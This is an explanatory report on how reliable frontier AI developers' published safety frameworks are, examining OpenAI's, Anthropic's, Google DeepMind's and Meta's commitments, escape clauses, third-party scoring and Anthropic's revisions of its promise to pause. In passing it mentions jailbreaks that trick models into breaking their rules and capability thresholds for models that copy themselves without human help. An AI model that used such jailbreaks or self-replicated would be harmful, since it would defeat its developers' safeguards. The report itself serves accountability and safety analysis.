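# How far AI developers' safety commitments can be relied on when progress is hard to predict

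## What developers have promised and what relying on it would require

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind. Since 2023, these three and at least nine other companies have published documents known as safety frameworks. In them, the companies say they will test their models, add protections, hold back a release or stop development if the models become dangerous enough to contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework.

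Most of these documents deal only with catastrophic risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines this roughly as the chance of harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives no figure and uses the term for the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy Californian and European law, sets a far lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses from a single incident. An accident that killed 500 people would meet that threshold but not the one in the *Preparedness Framework*. Comparing two promises therefore requires checking that they concern the same size of harm.

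The companies wrote their first frameworks before the dangerous models existed. In 2023, nobody could say whether a model able to coach an amateur through making a biological weapon was two years away or twenty. An if-then commitment lets a developer promise something useful without settling that question. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, gives the general form: if a model has capability X, then protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or development until they are. Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea, sees it as a compromise between people who expect the capability soon and people who expect it late or never. The first group expects to get safeguards soon, and the second expects to need little more than some testing. The arrangement works only if somebody notices when a model has reached capability X.

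### How an if-then commitment works

OpenAI's rule on biological weapons, in the April 2025 version of its framework, shows all the working parts.

OpenAI starts from a threat scenario, a specific account of how a model could lead to mass harm. In the biological scenario, a person with basic technical training wants to make a known biological weapon but lacks the know-how, and the model takes the place of an expert adviser. OpenAI sets thresholds for a type of capability only if the scenario is plausible, measurable, severe, out of reach with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or irremediable in its effects. If a danger fails any of these conditions, for instance because nobody yet knows how to measure it, OpenAI sets no threshold for it but may keep studying it.

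The next component is the capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires new safeguards. OpenAI has two, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat, which means help beyond what they could have got from the tools available in 2021. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or if it can carry out the whole process itself once someone connects it to laboratory equipment.

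The developer then has to find out whether the model has reached the threshold. Karnofsky describes an experiment that would settle this, in which determined amateurs would be given the model and some basic equipment, asked to build and release a weapon, and compared with a group that had no model. No one can run that experiment, so developers use evaluations (tests of what a model can do or tends to do) as substitutes. These range from laboratory tasks with harmless organisms to written questions. OpenAI runs automated tests and decides in advance which scores count as a warning. It can follow these tests with "deep dives", such as attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous behavior. It tests versions of the model that hardly ever refuse, because a determined attacker might get past the refusals.

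The quick tests are easier than the real task, so a model that does badly on them is probably not a capable weapons adviser, but doing well doesn't show that a model is one. Karnofsky's remedy is a buffer, in which the developer acts when the tests suggest that the capability is close, without waiting for proof that the model has it.

The trigger for the promised action is a decision by people. At OpenAI, the test results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, which judges whether the model has crossed the threshold. The group may weigh any other evidence it thinks relevant, so a high score does not by itself bring the full safeguards into force.

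If the committee finds that the model is at High, OpenAI must put two kinds of safeguards in place. To limit misuse, the company trains the model to refuse harmful requests, hardens it against "jailbreaks" (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules), monitors use, or restricts access to people it trusts. It must also protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, against theft. The safeguards against misuse do little without this protection because, as Karnofsky points out, anyone who has the weights may be able to undo the refusal training.

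The last step is the decision on release or further training. The Safety Advisory Group assesses whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI must not release a High model until its safeguards are sufficient. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI has promised to halt further development until it has specified what those would be. An escape clause lets OpenAI lower its requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided, among other things, that OpenAI says publicly that it is doing so.

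Employees of the company that made the promise make three judgments in this procedure: which scenarios to track, whether the model has crossed the line, and whether the safeguards are good enough. Those judgments aren't necessarily wrong, but because the promise depends on them, two honest readers of the same text could expect different things from it.

### From the first frameworks to the first triggers

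Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy (RSP) on 19 September 2023, with help from METR, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*. METR, then called ARC Evals, is a research group that tests models for dangerous abilities. A few days later, its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* proposed that such a policy cover limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. Perhaps the most notable feature of Anthropic's policy, according to the company's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, was a commitment to pause scaling or delay releases whenever its ability to build models outran its ability to follow its own safety procedures. Anthropic gave up the unconditional form of that promise in 2026. OpenAI followed with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind produced a similar document within months.

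Governments then asked the rest of the industry to do the same. At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the United Kingdom and South Korea announced that sixteen companies had agreed to a common set of commitments. The signatories included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Samsung, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Each also agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, to explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds, and "in the extreme" not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation could keep risks below them.

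That last undertaking is strong, but each company chooses its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and assesses for itself whether a model has breached them. The signatories also reserved the right to change their approach, as long as they explained the change publicly. The text contains no penalty and names no inspector. It is best read as a commitment to make further commitments, so its value depends on what each company then wrote.

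Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to twenty. Twelve of the twenty had published a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Of the other eight, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published none (01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI) and two, IBM and Samsung, that had published other kinds of documents.

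METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve, conditions for halting a release in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Comparing METR's lists shows that only six companies had all three: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Anthropic has rewritten its policy since that count. So a company can have a safety framework without having made a complete if-then commitment.

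For the first year and a half, the conditions that would trigger these commitments were hypothetical. Anthropic (2026) dates the first use of its stricter safeguards, which are mainly against chemical and biological weapons, to May 2025. It adds that California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish frameworks. OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out Critical capability in an unreleased model called Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by 1 September the company had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. It had meanwhile delayed parts of the model's development and release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release, with stronger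 protections, on 3 September. Because models now reach the thresholds, these promises can be judged by some of the developers' conduct as well as by their text.

### Sincere, credible, sufficient

A promise is sincere if the people making it mean it. It is credible if it gives good reason to expect that they will act as promised when needed. It would prevent the harm only if the promised action is enough. People discussing safety frameworks often infer one of these from another, usually assuming that a sincere promise would prevent the harm.

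Developers may make safety commitments sincerely and still not keep them. The executives who sign a framework in a quiet year may intend to stop training if the tests go badly. By the time that happens, they may have a rival a month behind them and investors who have paid for the next model, or they may have left the company. The Federation of American Scientists called the early pledges to restrict or pause development "costly signals" that Anthropic and OpenAI were serious. That seems a fair argument that the companies were sincere, but it is little evidence of what either would do later under pressure. In the same analysis, the Federation warned that loose wording, such as a "substantial" increase in risk, gives a developer room to interpret its promise in the less demanding way.

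A commitment can also be credible without being sincere. A company that thinks safety testing is a waste of money will still do it if skipping it would mean a large fine or the loss of an important contract.

A developer can keep a safety promise and still fail to prevent harm. Suppose a developer is certain to train its models to refuse questions about weapons, because it always has. If an attacker finds a jailbreak that works, the harm follows even though the developer has kept its word. Other measures would prevent harm, but a promise to take them can't be relied on. Anthropic cites a report by the research institute RAND on protecting model weights, which found that meeting its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible". A single company's promise to meet that standard next year would be an example.

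### Reliability as a chain of probabilities

These distinctions can be put into a rough calculation. Suppose that a particular developer does build a model capable of causing a catastrophe. Its framework prevents the harm only if four things happen in turn: the document covers this kind of danger, the trigger fires in time, the developer then keeps the promise, and the safeguard (or the halt) then works. The chance of all four is

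P(covered) × P(fires in time, given covered) × P(kept, given that it fired) × P(works, given that it was kept).

The figures below are invented. They are there to show the arithmetic, and they are not estimates for any company.

| Link | Invented probability | Whole chain if this link were certain |
|---|---|---|
| The document covers the danger | 0.8 | 0.45 |
| The trigger fires in time | 0.8 | 0.45 |
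| The developer keeps the promise | 0.7 | 0.51 |
| The safeguard works | 0.8 | 0.45 |

The product is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.36, so the framework fails in nearly two cases out of three, even though no single figure looks alarming. If the developer were certain to comply, the third figure would become 1 and the product would rise to 0.51, or about even odds. In this example, the developer's good faith can move the product only between 0 and 0.51, because it doesn't help with a danger the developer did not think of or a test that gives its result too late.

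Because of the word "given", the third figure is the chance that the company keeps this particular promise after the trigger has fired on a model that is probably the most valuable thing it owns, rather than the chance that it keeps its promises in general. A good record on promises that are easy to keep, such as publishing test results on time, could make that figure look higher than it is. Likewise, the fourth figure concerns the safeguards that the company can put in place at that moment, perhaps in a hurry.

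Unpredictable progress can weaken every link at once. If capabilities jump, the danger is more likely to be one that nobody wrote down, testers have less time to find it, a developer that stops loses more ground because its rivals are moving just as fast, and engineers have less time to build protections. Taking 0.1 off each figure gives 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21. An estimate averaged over slow and fast progress would hide this drop, even though people would most want a promise of restraint when progress is fast.

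Even a sound estimate of this kind would not give the chance of avoiding a catastrophe. The harm might never occur, because nobody tries to cause it or because another defense stops it. The developer might also have added the same safeguards without a framework, in which case the promise deserves less credit. The chain also covers only one company, and Anthropic argues in its 2026 policy that the overall danger depends on what several developers do. If a careful developer paused, careless ones could set the pace.

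The chain helps sort the evidence because each check bears mainly on one link. Reading the text closely and looking for what it omits helps check the first. The accuracy and speed of the evaluations bear on the second. Incentives, past conduct, later revisions, outside scrutiny and legal penalties bear on the third, and attempts to break the safeguards bear on the fourth. In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, Pistillo (2025) groups the published criticisms of frameworks into complaints that they are too vague, too narrow and too hard to verify. Narrowness is a problem for the first link, vagueness mostly for the second and poor verification for the third. None of these criticisms is directly about whether the safeguards work, and the early frameworks had little evidence to draw on about that. When only Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks, the Federation of American Scientists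 noted that there were no empirical studies of how well such measures prevent catastrophic risks.

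## Reading and scoring the text of a commitment

The safety frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind are each about twenty pages long. Most of each framework explains how the company thinks about risk, and only a few sentences would oblige the company to do something it did not want to do. Anyone relying on such a document should find those sentences and ask eight questions about each: who must act, what triggers the action, what the action is, what standard it must meet, when it is due, who decides, what exceptions exist, and who can amend the promise.

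OpenAI's promise about Critical cyber capability is good for practice because it is strong and takes up a single bullet point. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises that once a model reaches that level, the company will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

| Question | What to look for | OpenAI's clause on Critical cyber capability |
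|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | A named company or officer, rather than "developers" or "the field" | OpenAI |
| What triggers it? | An event that an outsider could recognize | OpenAI finds that a model with tools can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal alone |
| What action follows? | A verb with a visible result, such as "stop" or "withdraw", rather than "consider" | OpenAI halts further development |
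| To what standard? | A number, a test or a published scheme | A "Critical standard", which OpenAI had not yet written |
| By when? | A date or interval, and whether the action comes before the dangerous step | No deadline for the finding or for the halt |
| Who decides? | Whether the person who decides would also bear the cost of stopping | The chief executive or a delegate, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group |
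| What exceptions exist? | "Unless", "may" and "as appropriate", often pages away from the promise | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a rival acts without comparable ones |
| Who can amend it? | How fast, with what notice, and whether a change can apply to a model already under test | The same leadership, after advice from the same group, with no notice period |

The answers about exceptions and amendment are easy to miss, because they stand six and nine pages after the promise.

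The trigger is fairly concrete, because security experts could test whether a model on its own finds and exploits "zero-day" flaws (those the software's maker doesn't yet know about). They might still disagree about how many systems count as "many" and how well defended a system must be to count as "hardened".

Timing is a weaker point. OpenAI requires its automated tests before it deploys a model, but during development it tests only if its own forecasts suggest that the unfinished model could already pose a severe risk. If nobody forecasts the danger, the first compulsory test comes when development is nearly over and there is little left to halt. Unpredictable progress makes this more likely. OpenAI promises extra protections for any model it forecasts will reach Critical, but that helps only if the forecast is right. Even a warning score sets no deadline for a closer look, since the Safety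 Advisory Group chooses when to order one.

### What the key words leave open

OpenAI could specify a safeguard, meaning write down what it must achieve, without building or testing it. Read alone, the bullet point would let the company halt training, write a standard within a week and then resume. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI makes a stronger promise that a Critical model will have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development. Read together, the two passages most naturally mean that OpenAI must write the standard and then meet it before continuing. The company probably meant this, but an executive who wanted to resume sooner could cite the bullet point alone.

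OpenAI gave few clues about what a Critical standard would contain. Its appendix of example safeguards and security practices covers only the High level. The company wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, so it left this gap knowingly. The timing matters because once the trigger has been met, the people writing the standard know exactly which of their products it will delay, which they wouldn't know if they wrote it in advance.

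The meaning of "halt" is clear, but the clause does not specify what must stop. It might be training of the one model, training of its successors as well, or any project that uses the same methods. If only training stopped, OpenAI's staff could still use the model to write code for the next one. It is also unclear whether safety training counts as development. Barring OpenAI from making the model safer would be perverse, but an exception for safety work could grow to cover a good deal of development. Under the narrowest interpretation, OpenAI would have to stop one training run, and under the widest, its main business. The question became practical in August 2026 with OpenAI's Astra model.

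Minimizing a risk normally means making it as small as possible. Adding "sufficiently" means someone must decide how small is small enough, and OpenAI gives no figure for that. A more precise commitment would include a measurable result, for instance that skilled attackers given a week would get past the safeguards in fewer than one attempt in a hundred.

Without a figure, the meaning of "sufficiently" depends on who decides. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. It also appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and can act without the group, which, in OpenAI's words, "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The framework gives nobody outside the company a vote, but the board of directors can reverse a decision. That check works if the directors learn of the problem in time and are willing to overrule the chief executive.

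### The marginal-risk clause

OpenAI's escape clause, under the heading "Marginal risk", applies when a rival's model reaches High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. Attackers could then get the same help from that model, so OpenAI's own safeguards would prevent less harm.

Before relaxing its safeguards, OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that the rival has done this and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

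The duty to tell the public is probably the most useful of these limits, because outsiders can hold OpenAI to it. The duty to stay more protective than the rival is weaker than it looks, because it makes OpenAI's promise depend on the conduct of the least careful developer with a comparable model. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 of every 100 attempts at misuse and a rival's stop 40 (both figures are invented). If OpenAI judged the added risk to be small, it could go down to 45 and still be the more protective company. Other companies with the same clause could follow, each staying a little above 40, without breaking their word.

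There is a decent argument for such a clause. Determined attackers will go to the weakest model anyway, and a company that keeps to a fixed standard while its rivals ignore it may lose customers without making anyone safer. But not every attacker can get the rival's model, and the rival may repair or withdraw it after others have relaxed their standards. Several increases in risk can also add up to a significant one, even if each looks negligible to the company making it.

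It is unclear whether the clause applies to OpenAI's promise to halt. The clause lets OpenAI adjust "the level of safeguards", and a halt isn't a safeguard in the ordinary sense. But the halt lasts until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard, and a rival's recklessness could justify an easier standard, which would shorten the halt.

OpenAI may not need the exception clause to take a rival's behavior into account. When the Safety Advisory Group makes its ordinary judgment about whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, among other things. OpenAI does not require itself to acknowledge that judgment publicly.

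### Google DeepMind's and Meta's clauses

Other leading developers also compare themselves with rivals, but at a different point in the promise.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a "critical capability level" for cyberattacks, which a model reaches if it gives attackers enough help to cause additional harm "at severe scale". Google DeepMind accepts the risk of releasing such a model if its safeguards have brought the remaining risk "to an acceptable level", which is close to circular. The considerations it lists include what other public models can do and how well their makers protect them. Google DeepMind reasons that if similar models have few protections, its own release probably adds little risk. It does not commit to announcing when it relies on this reasoning, or to remaining more careful than the makers of those models.

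Google DeepMind promises much less than OpenAI about what it will do once a model reaches a threshold. Its framework requires safeguards against misuse "only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development". A model that reaches the cyber threshold can't go on general release until an internal body has seen a "safety case", a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and has accepted that risk. The only condition on further development is that Google DeepMind either protects the model's weights to a recommended level of security or decides that "the level of security applied is adequate". The framework identifies the decision-maker only as "the appropriate governance function", so an outsider can't tell which people to hold responsible.

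In its 2025 framework, Meta clearly promises to stop development if safeguards fail. But Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that this promise applies only if Meta's model "would uniquely enable execution of a threat scenario". If another company's model already makes the same attack possible, the promise does not apply.

OpenAI puts the comparison with rivals in an exception, Google DeepMind puts it in the standard, and Meta put it in the trigger. This choice affects what outsiders can see. OpenAI must announce that it has used its exception. Google DeepMind weighs the comparison as one consideration in a private judgment, but a regulator or journalist could at least ask about the decision, whereas at Meta there might be no decision to ask about.

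### From reading to scoring

Working through a clause like this is slow, and two careful readers may disagree about how much a flaw matters. With a scoring scheme, they have to state their standards and weights. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes a scheme with seven broad criteria, such as robustness, and 21 indicators that make the criteria more concrete. A reader gives the framework one of six grades, from A to F, on each criterion.

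They did not apply the rubric themselves. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit research group, thought that criteria as broad as robustness did not specify which practices would earn a good grade, so they replaced the rubric's criteria with 65 narrower ones adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They then scored the twelve published frameworks on each.

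That made 780 judgments. For each one, the team published a score, the passages it relied on, its reasoning and a suggested improvement. A company scores 0% if it does not mention the subject, 10% for a bare mention, 25% for a partial treatment, 50% for a moderate one and 75% for a thorough one, with 90% and 100% for exceptional cases. A commitment that says "we may" scores lower than one that says "we will". One researcher scored three of the four dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then checked all the results for consistency.

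Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, G42 at 24%, Meta at 21%, Google DeepMind at 20%, Microsoft and Amazon at 18% each, xAI and NVIDIA at 16% each, Magic at 11%, Naver at 10% and Cohere at 8%. The median was 18%. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, according to a disclosure in the study, so G42's third place deserves some caution.

| Dimension | What it covers | Median | Best company | Best existing practices combined |
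|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Listing known dangers, searching for new ones, working out how harm could happen | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Saying how much risk is acceptable and setting thresholds to match | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards, security and continued monitoring | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who challenges them and who audits the result | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

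None of the twelve companies expressed the risk it would accept as a severity multiplied by a probability. None set a firm numerical target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. All twelve scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report.

The last column of the table shows how an imaginary company would score if it copied the best existing answer to all 65 criteria. It would score 54% overall, three times the median. On 16 criteria, the top score belonged to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues regard as the frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). Amazon, for instance, gave the most detailed account of how it protects model weights, and only G42 had set up a proper risk committee of managers.

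The 54% is good evidence that companies could write stronger promises, since some company has already written each one, but it is weaker evidence that one company could keep them all. A promise is less of a burden on a company whose models are nowhere near the thresholds, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that this might explain some of the high scores of companies outside the frontier.

### How OpenAI scored 33%

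Each dimension counts for a quarter of the total. Within risk identification, the study weights covering known risks at 40%, looking for unknown ones at 20% and modeling how harm could occur at 40%. OpenAI scored 63%, 0% and 18% on these. The study scores the other dimensions the same way.

| Dimension | Weights × OpenAI's scores | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 0.40 × 63 + 0.20 × 0 + 0.40 × 18 | 32 |
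| Risk analysis and evaluation | 0.35 × 16 + 0.65 × 34 | 28 |
| Risk treatment | 0.50 × 37 + 0.50 × 39 | 38 |
| Risk governance | 0.25 × 28 + 0.20 × 48 + 0.20 × 25 + 0.20 × 45 + 0.10 × 20 + 0.05 × 53 | 35 |
| Total | (32 + 28 + 38 + 35) ÷ 4 | 33 |

The promise to halt development hardly affects this total. The criterion is worth 20% of a group that makes up 65% of the analysis dimension, which is a quarter of the whole, so it accounts for about 3% of the score (0.20 × 0.65 × 0.25 = 0.0325). OpenAI got half marks for it, the joint highest score, because it promises to halt at Critical but does not mention withdrawing models already in use. That contributes about 1.6 of OpenAI's 33 points. If OpenAI deleted the promise, it would fall to just under 32% and remain comfortably second. Having a board committee that oversees risk contributes more, about 2.3 points (0.90 × 0.50 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.0225).

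These weights are reasonable enough for a study of risk management as a whole, but someone who mainly wants to know whether OpenAI would stop should look up that one criterion and ignore the total.

Individual criteria are also useful for comparing two versions of the same document. Google DeepMind and xAI both revised their frameworks while the SaferAI team was at work. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold partly by a doubling in the speed of AI progress compared with 2020–2024. It changed this to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" and kept that wording in version 3.1. It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "governance function". xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. The team lowered the scores on the affected criteria. It added that the companies might have had good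 reasons, or might have changed only what they tell the public, but neither had explained the changes clearly.

Scores go out of date when companies revise their documents. The study covers the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced, and a version of Google DeepMind's framework that predates version 3.1. SaferAI updated its online ranking in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

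### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The fourth edition of its index, published in July 2026, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, only one of which covers their safety frameworks. Seven outside experts awarded the grades from evidence the institute had collected up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with 2.66 on a scale from 0 to 4.3, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. No company scored above a C+ overall, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

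For safety frameworks alone, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. It used SaferAI's indicators and some of SaferAI's evidence, but its experts chose their own weights. They put Google DeepMind ahead of Meta, whereas SaferAI had put Meta ahead by one point. The texts had changed between the two assessments, and a one-point gap is too small to mean much when the scoring involves this much judgment.

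Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D- for their frameworks, although neither has published one. The reviewers gave them some credit for having safety teams and signing general commitments. The grade therefore measures more than a company's written promises.

One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Reviewers also criticized OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their own promises to pause. Anthropic still had the highest framework grade of the nine companies, because its document was the most detailed on definitions, thresholds and outside review. The criticism and the grade can both be right, since a grade for the whole document can stay high even when the company removes the sentence that mattered most to a particular reader.

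### What a score cannot show

A score for a text measures what a company has written. Stelling and colleagues note that such a score will underrate a company with careful habits and a short document, and overrate one with poor habits and a fine document. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a published safety report, although it had committed to sharing test results. The Future of Life Institute looks at a wider range of evidence but has a similar problem, since it can't verify what companies report about themselves and has to assume they are telling the truth.

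A company also earns credit in the SaferAI scores for having a procedure, whether or not the procedure is good. It can define its capability thresholds precisely but set them so high that a dangerous model would not reach them. It can also promise an outside audit and then hire a weak auditor. The scoring team would need internal documents and test data to detect either problem.

The totals are averages, so a strength in one area offsets a gap in another on paper, but often not in practice. A framework with full marks for identification, analysis and governance and none for treatment would score 75%, although a gap in one area is enough to let the harm happen. For the same reason, the 54% score for the best existing practices doesn't mean they have a 54% chance of working.

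Publishing scores may also change what companies write, which is partly the purpose. A company that wants a better grade might replace a vague commitment with a firm one that it intends to keep, or it might write a firm one just to score well. Both companies would get the same score and look equally reliable until the condition that triggers the commitment is met.

### Is the field just too young?

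The comparison with aviation and nuclear power is arguably unfair to the companies. Those industries developed their methods over decades, largely by learning from accidents, while most AI developers wrote their first frameworks in 2024 or 2025. Stelling and colleagues accept much of this, calling their benchmark aspirational and saying that low scores may be natural for such a new field. Vague wording may also be sensible while nobody knows which safeguards will work, because a company that commits too early to the wrong measure may waste effort on it.

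The defense is strongest for risk analysis. Even the best existing practices combined score only 39% there, which suggests that nobody yet knows how to quantify the chance of an AI catastrophe or show that a given safeguard keeps that chance below a limit, so companies have no method to adopt.

Immature science is a much less convincing explanation for low scores on governance, where the companies' best practices combined would score 75% but the median company scores 20%. Banks and airlines have long had risk officers, internal auditors and board risk committees, and setting them up requires no advance in the science of AI. Yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and eight scored zero on having an executive responsible for risk.

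The newness of these frameworks explains a low score but doesn't make the promise more useful. If a company writes "as appropriate" because the science is uncertain, its reason is honest, but an outsider still can't predict what the company will do. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the current frameworks are better for helping companies learn than for holding them to account. Someone deciding how far to rely on a framework needs it to hold the company to account.

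## Following the revisions: Anthropic's promise to pause

Even a careful reading of a safety framework is accurate only until the company revises it. Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026. Only the first four include its unconditional promise to pause if safety fell behind.

A company can have good reasons to revise its framework. Anthropic wrote its first rules for models that nobody had built, so some of the rules were bound to be wrong, and keeping those would help no one. Five questions help to distinguish a correction from a retreat: whether the clause was already about to apply when the company changed it, whether the change tightened or loosened the duty, what notice and reasons the company gave, who approved the change, and what replaced the old duty.

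The timing of a revision probably deserves the most weight. A company that loosens a rule years before it could apply has most likely learned something, but when the change comes only a few weeks before, outsiders can't tell whether the company learned something or wanted to avoid delaying a product.

Comparing the two texts directly is also useful, because a company's summary of its changes may omit the most important one. Anthropic links to marked-up comparisons for most of its small revisions, but not for version 3.0, which removed the promise to pause. In the changelog, Anthropic describes that version as a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers to an announcement that does not contain the word "pause".

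### What version 1.0 promised

In September 2023, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety procedures fell behind. It used "scaling" to mean making models more capable, through more computing power or better algorithms, so the promise covered development as well as release.

Anthropic grouped the procedures into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. It classified its models at the time as ASL-2. A model would need ASL-3 protections if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic promised to have the security measures ready before training such a model and the measures against misuse ready before deploying it.

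The promise contained no exception for competition. In a footnote, Anthropic said that just because other companies' models pose a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to." It told readers to expect "difficult, binding constraints" that might become relevant within a year or two. The policy was always open to amendment, with a formal process for changing the levels. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above undefined, but promised to write the tests for ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model, so that rules would always be in place for the next model.

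### Eight revisions

| Version | Main changes | Effect on Anthropic's duties | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Allows six months between full rounds of tests instead of three; turns the self-replication threshold into a "checkpoint" that calls for more testing; adds a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Mostly looser | Anthropic had just missed the three-month interval |
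| 2.1, March 2025 | Adds a threshold for helping state weapons programs; drops the promise to write the next level's tests in advance | Mixed | ASL-3 came into use within two months |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Excludes sophisticated insiders from the thieves that ASL-3 security must stop | Looser | ASL-3 came into use the same month |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Replaces the duty to pause with plans, goals and reports | Looser on pausing, tighter on disclosure | Anthropic was finding its AI research threshold harder to rule out |
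| 3.1, April 2026 | Clarifies the AI research threshold; adds that Anthropic may pause voluntarily | Little change | Readers had questioned the wording |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Lets an oversight body request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Tighter | No threshold at issue |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Rewrites the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons | Probably looser | Anthropic still treated the capability as a future one |
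| 3.4, July 2026 | Narrows the AI research threshold; gives fewer employees the full risk reports; requires Anthropic to disclose redactions | Mixed | Anthropic said four months later that it had met the threshold |

The first three revisions kept the duty to pause but changed when it would apply and how much it would require. Version 2.2 still opens with Anthropic describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

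Alongside version 2.0, Anthropic published a review of its own compliance. It had finished one round of tests three days late, a trivial lapse that it reported voluntarily. In one domain, its tests also weren't designed to establish the safety margin it had promised, equal to a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic resolved both failures by changing the rules: the new version lengthened the three-month interval between tests and dropped the fixed margin. Its reasons were respectable, since the shorter interval had led to rushed testing and nobody could calculate such a margin with confidence.

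Version 2.1 weakened the promise to pause more than its modest changelog entry suggests. Anthropic stopped promising to define the next safety level's tests in advance, arguing that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. That may well be better science, but within two months ASL-3 was in use, and the old promise would then have required finished tests for ASL-4. Anthropic later gave the difficulty of its higher levels, which were largely undefined, as a reason for rewriting the policy, though it was partly responsible for leaving them undefined.

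The two threshold changes of 2026 show that redefining a threshold can change when a duty applies, even if the duty itself stays the same. Version 3.0 set the threshold for new biological weapons at models that "significantly help" a moderately resourced team backed by experts. Since version 3.3, Anthropic has asked whether the model can substitute for one of the few world-leading specialists such a team would otherwise have to recruit. The newer test is more precise, and a model would probably have to be more capable to meet it.

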